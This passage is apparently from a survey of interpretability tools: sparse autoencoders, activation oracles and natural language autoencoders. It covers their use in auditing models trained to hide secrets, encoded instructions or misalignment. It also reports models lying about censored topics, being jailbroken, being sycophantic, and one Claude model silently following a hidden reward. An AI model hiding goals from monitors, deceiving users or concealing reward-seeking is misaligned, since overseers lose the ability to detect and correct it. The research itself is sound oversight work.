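Both could be true, because features differ so much. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, most of the selected features failed to induce misalignment, but one did so in most of Gemma 3 27B's answers. An average over many features would look poor, while a researcher who tried dozens and kept the best would be satisfied. Finding a good feature takes work, though, whereas a steering vector can be calculated from two contrasting sets of text without a search.

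### Dictionaries that are partly random

An SAE could score well on a standard test because it has so many directions to choose from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by limiting what parts of an SAE could learn. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder trained. In another, the encoder weights stayed random, so which texts activated each feature was largely random too. In a third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

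The researchers compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 74,000 features. One test, RAVEL, uses features to edit a fact. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

| SAE | Fraction of variance explained | RAVEL score |
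|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The first column is for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160, and the second for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more.

Labels fitted almost as well when directions stayed near their random start, averaging a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for full training. In a probing test that used only the single best feature for each concept, fixed random directions and trained ones both reached an accuracy of 0.70 (guessing would give 0.50) at an L0 of 225.

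These results are less damaging than they first appear. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. The turned unit vector is 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The encoder was also completely free to train. The two versions with a fixed random part did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

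The probing result is harder to dismiss. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept, so a good score for the best feature is weak evidence that the SAE has found anything real. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that directions stay close to their starting points in ordinary training, which may partly explain why different seeds lead to different features.

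In a separate test, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. Top-k recovered the most, at 43%. When all directions were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% and the other designs recovered almost none.

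Top-k was the best design at finding known features, although its features depended more on the seed than those of L1-trained SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The invented features occurred independently of each other, which real concepts don't, so it would be premature to prefer Qwen-Scope to Gemma Scope 2 on this evidence. The result does show that an SAE can have an FVE of 0.7 and still miss most of the features in the data. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

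### How reliable SAEBench is

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It includes probing, automatic labelling, RAVEL and two tests that remove a concept and measure the effect on probes. Chanin checked six of its measures by repeating them with different random seeds and tracking their scores as SAEs trained. He also applied the measures that could run on artificial data to SAEs whose true quality he could calculate.

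Both concept-removal tests failed. At one of their settings, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Scores on one of the tests, spurious correlation removal, could also be negatively correlated with true quality.

This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that they get the best or nearly the best results on probing, targeted concept removal and spurious correlation removal. The last two appear to be the tests that Chanin advises against. The evidence on absorption doesn't depend on those tests.

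The most reliable measure was a newer probing test, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, that used 113 datasets instead of the original five. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, classifiers limited to one feature per concept averaged 76% accuracy, and those limited to five averaged 80%. Repeating the test changed these figures by only a few tenths of a percentage point. A few features can therefore separate a wide range of concepts that nobody specified when training the SAE.

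Even this test distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Small improvements that developers report from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

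### Whether "reasoning" features track reasoning

Researchers often find features for a behaviour by comparing texts with and without it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this method finds features that respond to vocabulary instead. A model's step-by-step reasoning contains many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature for one of these words would be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

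Researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they selected the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between reasoning and other text, and listed the words on which each feature fired most strongly. They then inserted a few of those words into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. No feature passed every test. Steering with the features barely changed benchmark results.

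The paper argues mathematically that sparsity favours words. Suppose an activation contains a "wait" component of strength 1 in one direction and a reasoning component of the same total strength spread evenly over 100 directions, with a value of 0.1 in each. If the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.4 and the dictionary contains exactly these directions, the best solution reduces every value by 0.2 and sets any value below 0.2 to zero. The "wait" component keeps a value of 0.8, while all 100 parts of the reasoning component become zero.

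Ma and colleagues set a strict standard. A feature must respond to reasoning in general, keep responding however the reasoning is paraphrased, and not respond to typical reasoning words in other text. A model might have separate features for correcting itself, comparing options and drawing conclusions, each partly tied to its usual wording. None of these would pass, even if together they tracked the reasoning well. Still, the result is a good reason to test features on text with misleading vocabulary before naming them after a behaviour. Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier needs the same check because it selects features by a similar comparison.

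### Finding concepts that nobody specified

An SAE can draw attention to unexpected concepts that a probe would miss because no one had thought to label them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title recommends using SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to compare language models. It trains the SAE on vectors that combine a representation of each word in context with the probabilities the models gave that word. The aim is to find features for specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another, without choosing the categories in advance.

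Seed instability is less of a problem when researchers use a dictionary to find hypotheses to test. If its features lead a researcher to suspect that a model does badly on some type of text, the researcher can check this on fresh examples. The finding doesn't depend on whether a second SAE would have led to the same hypothesis, and a second SAE might lead to another one worth checking.

Some features also seem to affect the output in predictable ways. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigerated". In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of features qualified, though the share depends on the thresholds used.

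They then switched off 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the model's score for the token that each feature promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for control features that fired at the same position and had directions of the same length. Some effect is to be expected, because the researchers selected features whose directions line up with particular output tokens. The test supports interpreting those features by the tokens they promote, but provides little evidence about the other three-quarters.

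### Matching formal statements

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (October 2026) found that SAE features clearly beat the activations they came from at matching mathematical problems written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, with the same problems in other proof languages. They ran each statement through a language model, averaged its SAE feature values over all tokens, and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity.

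Before comparing two statements, they multiplied each feature's value by a weight for rarity:

weight = log(N / (1 + number of statements on which the feature fires))

where N is the number of statements and negative weights become zero. With 1,000 statements, a feature that fires on nine of them gets a weight of 4.6, one that fires on 499 gets 0.7, and one that fires on all of them gets zero. Common features that any two statements share therefore have little influence.

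The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B. Each score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so a correct match ranked first scores 1 and one ranked fourth scores 0.25.

| Task | Averaged activations | SAE features with rarity weights | Random dictionary with rarity weights | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.961 | 0.865 | 0.825 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.615 |
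| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.741 |
| Code, average over seven programming languages | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.417 | 0.468 |

The random dictionary, with the same width and sparsity as the SAE, did worse than the plain activations on every task in the study. Learned directions therefore mattered here, unlike in the single-feature probing test by Korznikov and colleagues. The rarity weights mattered just as much, since without them the SAE features did worse than the activations in most comparisons.

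On Metamath, the SAE beat the averaged activations by a huge margin, mostly because the averaged activations did so badly. Simple text matching, which needs no language model, did almost as well as the SAE. The HOL Light result is more convincing because the SAE beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

The benefit almost disappeared on code, where the average score rose by 0.01 with Gemma and fell by about as much with Llama 3.1 8B. Programs often keep the same variable names across languages, so matching the text already works well. An embedding model trained for retrieval also did better than the SAE on formal mathematics, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99, though Yang and colleagues suspect it may have seen these problems in training.

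The SAE also lets researchers trace each match to particular features. In another task, the SAE method correctly matched "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in a second, and two features for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity. The averaged activations ranked a class for car engines first, and they offer no comparable way to find out why.

### DeepMind's change of priority

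Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given lower priority to "fundamental research on tools like SAEs" before it released Gemma Scope 2, the largest set of SAEs. Giving other researchers existing tools is separate from that research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* refers readers to another post for the team's reasons and says the team still hopes the suite will be useful to the community. The team expected the newer Gemma 3 models to allow the study of more complex behaviour than Gemma 2.

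The uses it suggests for the SAEs are also practical, and include steering, tracing a behaviour to features, and examining directions that a researcher has already found with supervised methods. In the last case, the dictionary helps to interpret a probe instead of competing with it. These uses do not require the dictionary to be the only correct one, but the user still has to test the features involved.

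## Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question about it, such as whether it represents the prompt as a test, and writes an answer. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can search the dictionary for a feature that matches the question, but there may not be one.

The idea goes back to two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. Both insert an activation from one prompt into another prompt, either in place of a token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) or at a later layer, and let the model continue the text. The model has not been trained on this kind of input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) added that training in *LatentQA*. They put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, before a user's message, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a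 copy of the target model to give those answers from activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents this training as a remedy for Patchscopes' problem with unfamiliar input, but lists generalisation to new activations as a remaining challenge.

Until late 2025, tools that answered questions about activations were limited to narrow tasks, such as describing a system prompt or a model's beliefs about its user. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried to train one that could answer any question.

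### How the activation enters the prompt

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, then one question mark for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the oracle's own activation at each question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the question mark and v is the activation from the target model. As in SAEVerbalizer, the method rescales v before adding it, here to exactly the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, a difference between two activations, or a feature direction from an SAE.

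Pan and colleagues replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, activation lengths grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding the two.

For the open models, training changed only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. It took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Three kinds of training data

The training set has about a million examples, with activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model.

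| Data | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, from LatentQA | 64,000 | Answer questions about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone it should take |
| Classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true |
| Text prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that come just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives |

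The third task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. Half of its examples give the oracle a single activation. In the classification data, two-thirds of the examples give it only one, because an oracle with activations for the whole text could reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

To measure the effect of diverse training data, the researchers added the three kinds of data one at a time and tested the oracles on tasks unlike those in training. The full mixture scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Part of this improvement comes from having more examples. For a fairer comparison, they trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one whose mixture was 60% text prediction beat the one trained only on questions and classification on most measures, and the oracle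 trained on the full million examples did better still.

How much the other training data helps depends on the model. On the three secret-keeping tests described below, oracles for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B trained only on LatentQA's questions were about as good as the best earlier interpretability methods. The Qwen3-8B oracle trained only on those questions did poorly until it was also trained on the other data.

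The researchers also trained the oracle to answer questions about SAE features of Qwen3-8B, using labels generated by GPT-5 mini for about $1,000. The oracle became much better at describing features, but its descriptions were no better than the labels, and it barely improved on the auditing tests. The researchers left this data out of the final training mixture.

### Four auditing tasks

The main tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour or piece of knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to the model organisms made from that model. They compared the oracles with white-box methods, which use a model's internals, and black-box methods, which use only its input and output.

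| Task | Target model | What is hidden | Best white-box baseline | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word the model hints at but never says | Logit lens, 4% | 21% |
| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | The user's gender | SAE features | Better than the SAE baseline |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Logit lens, 52% | 59% |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Activation Difference Lens, about 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 |

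The logit lens finds which tokens an activation from the middle of the model would promote, using the same calculation that produces Neuronpedia's token lists for features. The Activation Difference Lens subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and interprets the difference with Patchscopes and steering.

The baselines for the three secret-keeping tasks came from earlier work that had built a separate procedure for each task. The oracle needed only one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The researchers wrote two questions per task and used a validation set to choose between them. On Taboo, the single activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn gave noticeably better results than activations for the whole prompt, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this in advance.

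The oracle beat the other white-box methods on the encoded instruction but lost to prompting. A reply in the discussion of the work by Karvonen and colleagues gives a likely reason. The target model had learned to decode the instruction, so the right prompt could make it decode the text and write out the result. The oracle could use only what the model had already decoded in its activations.

The score of 2 out of 5 for emergent misalignment means the auditor identified the rough topic of the fine-tuning, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. The researchers argue this was close to the highest score possible, since five of the six models showed almost no misalignment outside their topic. But their grading scheme gives 3 points for identifying the topic and hinting that something is wrong. The models still gave harmful advice on that topic, so a better auditor could presumably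 have scored 3.

Success on tests with model organisms may also not carry over to real post-training, which changes a model in many ways at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. Ordinary chat made up half of the training data for the harmful-advice models, and 90% for Taboo and User Gender, to reduce this effect.

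### Which models have an oracle

The oracles released with the paper include ones for the chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also trained one for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model.

Other teams have since trained more activation oracles. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that follows a newer method by Choi and colleagues. This method takes activations from every layer of the target model and inserts each into the matching layer of the oracle. The original method inserts all activations into an early layer of the oracle, regardless of which layer they came from.

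### A decoder that answers through sparse concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, combined a text reader with a sparse dictionary so that people could trace its answers. For each token, an encoder converts the activation into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

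The decoder, a copy of the target model, receives only a′ and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on web text cut into passages of 48 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the first 32 tokens. The encoder turned the activations of tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder used these to predict the last 16 tokens. The concepts are therefore trained to help predict the text that follows, rather than to reconstruct the activation as an SAE's features are. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

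With enough training, this decoder was as accurate on user attributes it hadn't trained on as one that received the full activations. A decoder limited to an ordinary SAE's features did poorly.

In another test, the researchers used jailbreaks to get bomb-making instructions and similar content from Llama, then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often without the sparse step, so the 16 concepts per token had left out important information.

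Tracing answers back to concepts gave mixed evidence. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason, but in about half the cases the decoder's answer included legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose label covers legal contexts. That label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless prompts.

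A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. In earlier experiments, suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake.

### Recovered text and prior knowledge

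*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) reports tests of the released Qwen3 oracles on ordinary models instead of model organisms. In one set of 77 probes, 49.4% of responses were too generic to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" on a maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

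One reason a correct answer can still be misleading is that the oracle may be reconstructing nearby text from the activation, which researchers call text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the words around it, and the oracle learned to reconstruct such words from 600,000 training examples. If the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase, which anyone could read in the text.

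The other reason is that the oracle is a language model with its own knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could read those details from the activation, infer that the user is Irish, and present that as the model's belief.

Karvonen and colleagues included one test that avoids both problems. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations for a sentence containing only a person's name. The sentence didn't mention the person's favourite food or sport, and the researchers had shuffled these facts so that a name gave no clue to them. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The Claude oracle reached 35%. The oracles were clearly extracting some information from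 the activations, but the fine-tuned models themselves could answer over 80% of the same questions.

### The incomplete-puzzle test

Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version was complete and the other lacked information the model needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then found 54 short stretches of the model's reasoning that would fit either version, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations on these tokens and asked whether the model was missing information.

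In the key condition, the model worked on the incomplete problem, but the researchers replaced its words where the activations were read with words from the complete problem. The tokens at that point were then the same in both cases, and only the preceding context differed.

| Problem | Words at the point of reading | Answers reporting missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
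| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

With identical tokens, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it almost never named what was missing (the post gives both 0 and 1 out of 54). It also reported that information was missing from most of the complete problems.

The result is weaker evidence against the oracle than it looks, because the activations on a few neutral words may not contain the information that the problem is incomplete. A probe trained to distinguish the two versions could have shown whether they do, but the study reports a probe only for a different test.

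### Why a model backtracks

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with a word like "Wait". The researchers collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen3-32B where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

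They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model backtracked for a different reason, while the tokens that the oracle read stayed the same. In one case, the model had been checking 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit". The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of the 15 cases, and in each of those the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it read.

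The oracle must have used the activations here, because with the tokens alone it would have given the same answer in both versions. But it extracted recent text, which an auditor could simply read.

### Censored topics

Qwen3 models contain information about events that the Chinese government censors, but they often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, with three questions on each.

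The oracle detected censorship in five of the nine answers when given activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in five. The sample is small, but it showed no benefit from the activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it already knew the facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened its censorship.

### Where the oracles gave a signal

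The clearest success was with steering. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the model's activations, too weak for another language model to notice anything in the output, but the oracle described the model as adventurous and thinking about the sea. This may help explain the good results on model organisms, since narrow fine-tuning also adds a fairly constant bias to the activations.

The oracles also did well at tasks close to their training. The oracle had an F1 of 0.45 at predicting the previous token in a chain of thought, compared with 0.20 for a language model that received only the same tokens as text. For the next token, the scores were 0.38 and 0.30. The oracle picked the correct reason for backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for the text-only model. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

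The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future tests use tasks that can't be solved by recovering the nearby text. It also recommends running the oracle again without activations, as in the censorship test, to find out how much it can answer from its own knowledge.

### A reply and a better oracle

In June, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which introduced new training data and a set of tests called AObench. The team included Karvonen, who had worked on the original oracles, and Nanda, who had worked on the critical study.

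They dispute one of the negative results. Jakkli and colleagues had tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy, here a model changing its answer to match a user's stated preference. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic response scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The oracle's best AUC was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it had trained on.

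Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance result mostly to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but an AUC of 0.83 when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC. The tendency to answer "No" would have lowered that AUC only if the earlier study had scored the written answers instead of the probabilities. Sample size may matter more, because the earlier test had only 10 prompts of each kind, too few to distinguish a moderate signal from chance.

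*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment" and compares the scores of the two words. To guard against a similar bias, it asks the question with the words in both orders.

The reply also shows that the original oracle does better with activations from more tokens. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10, still a low score, with the last 50. With about 20 tokens it matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. In the earlier study, the oracle had read activations from only a handful of tokens at a time.

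To train a better oracle, Bauer and colleagues replaced LatentQA's questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude split the target model's own reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. This is meant to reward the oracle for reading more than nearby words.

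They also trained on text that the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted vector. On AObench, where guessing scores 0, the total score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. With the new questions alone, it rose to 0.310. Doubling the strength made little difference overall, but it raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and those in usability substantial.

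In one check related to text recovery, they trained a comparison model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would have little advantage over a text-based monitor for ordinary use. It could still help show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or help audit a model whose fine-tuning has hidden something.

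They expect natural language autoencoders to become a better starting point for oracles than text prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already fine-tuned one such autoencoder on LatentQA's data to answer questions.

Users also have to decide which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle answers in plain text, which doesn't show how certain the oracle is. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the examples, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. It therefore discarded about 60% of the examples that a single answer would have got right.

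Agreement between an oracle's answers doesn't show that they are correct, because the oracle can make the same mistake every time. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems before the model had written anything. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the correct result was 138 or −8369.

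## Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, whereas the user of an activation oracle has to know what to ask. The main training of an NLA needs no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. It uses two models: the verbalizer, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that description.

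### From activation to description and back

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets of text about an activation and contains one placeholder token. The method replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, scaled to a fixed length:

input at the placeholder = α × h / ‖h‖

Here h is the activation and α is the chosen length. An α of roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer works, and it makes the vector much longer than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that this long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can process it. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens.

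The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It processes the description, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) turns its activation on the last token, a, into the reconstruction:

ĥ = W a + b

Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the activation h, scaled to length 1, and its reconstruction ĥ. If the reconstruction also has length 1, this distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.2.

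### Why only the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning

At each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and then both models update. The reconstructor's task is ordinary regression, with a description as input and a known vector as target. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so one can calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce it.

This doesn't work for the verbalizer because its weights affect the error only through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes either "rabbit" or "mouse", with nothing in between to adjust towards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. For the open models they used GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last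 less likely. The reconstructor used to score the descriptions stays fixed within each step, but improves from one step to the next.

### Keeping the descriptions readable

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in English or even to make sense, since any string of tokens that the reconstructor could decode would work. The method relies on two safeguards against meaningless or non-English descriptions.

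The first is a warm start. An untrained copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding, so it writes nonsense, and training from there is unstable. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from Claude's answer. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

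The second safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. It makes the verbalizer less likely to drift into a code that only the reconstructor can use.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

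The researchers acknowledge that the warm start also introduces unknown biases, because Claude saw only the text and its summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing. The verbalizer keeps Claude's style of short paragraphs throughout training. It also sometimes quotes the original text word for word, which helps the reconstructor but gives the reader nothing new. It can't copy everything, because the training texts are longer than the descriptions.

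### Changing a planned rhyme

In the first case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this rhyme internally before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation on the line break also mentioned a rabbit several times, along with made-up details such as a white jacket.

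To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a steering direction, which they added to the model's activation on the line break only:

h′ = h + s × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

At a strength s of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

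The direction clearly affected the last word, but neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The model therefore didn't make a new plan that fitted the first line. Both words also appeared in the edited description, so the steering may simply have made them more likely.

In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, and steered the model with the resulting direction. This made odd answers much more common, with a larger increase than steering with a random direction produced, and every answer was still a number. The edit only changed whether even numbers were rewarded or penalised, so the effect is harder to explain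 as promoting a word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

The choice of layer also matters. Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

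### English prompts answered in Russian

Some early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then collected five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for names of languages. In every transcript, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

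The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on very slight evidence, that the user was a native speaker of another language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer the user's native language from clues in the prompt. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

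This is good evidence that NLAs can be useful, because the faulty data exists whether or not one trusts the descriptions. Wrong-language answers alone might have led someone to suspect the training data, but the descriptions pointed to a particular fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask an oracle the right question. Even if they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, an oracle could have guessed the answer from the question.

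### Five tests with known answers

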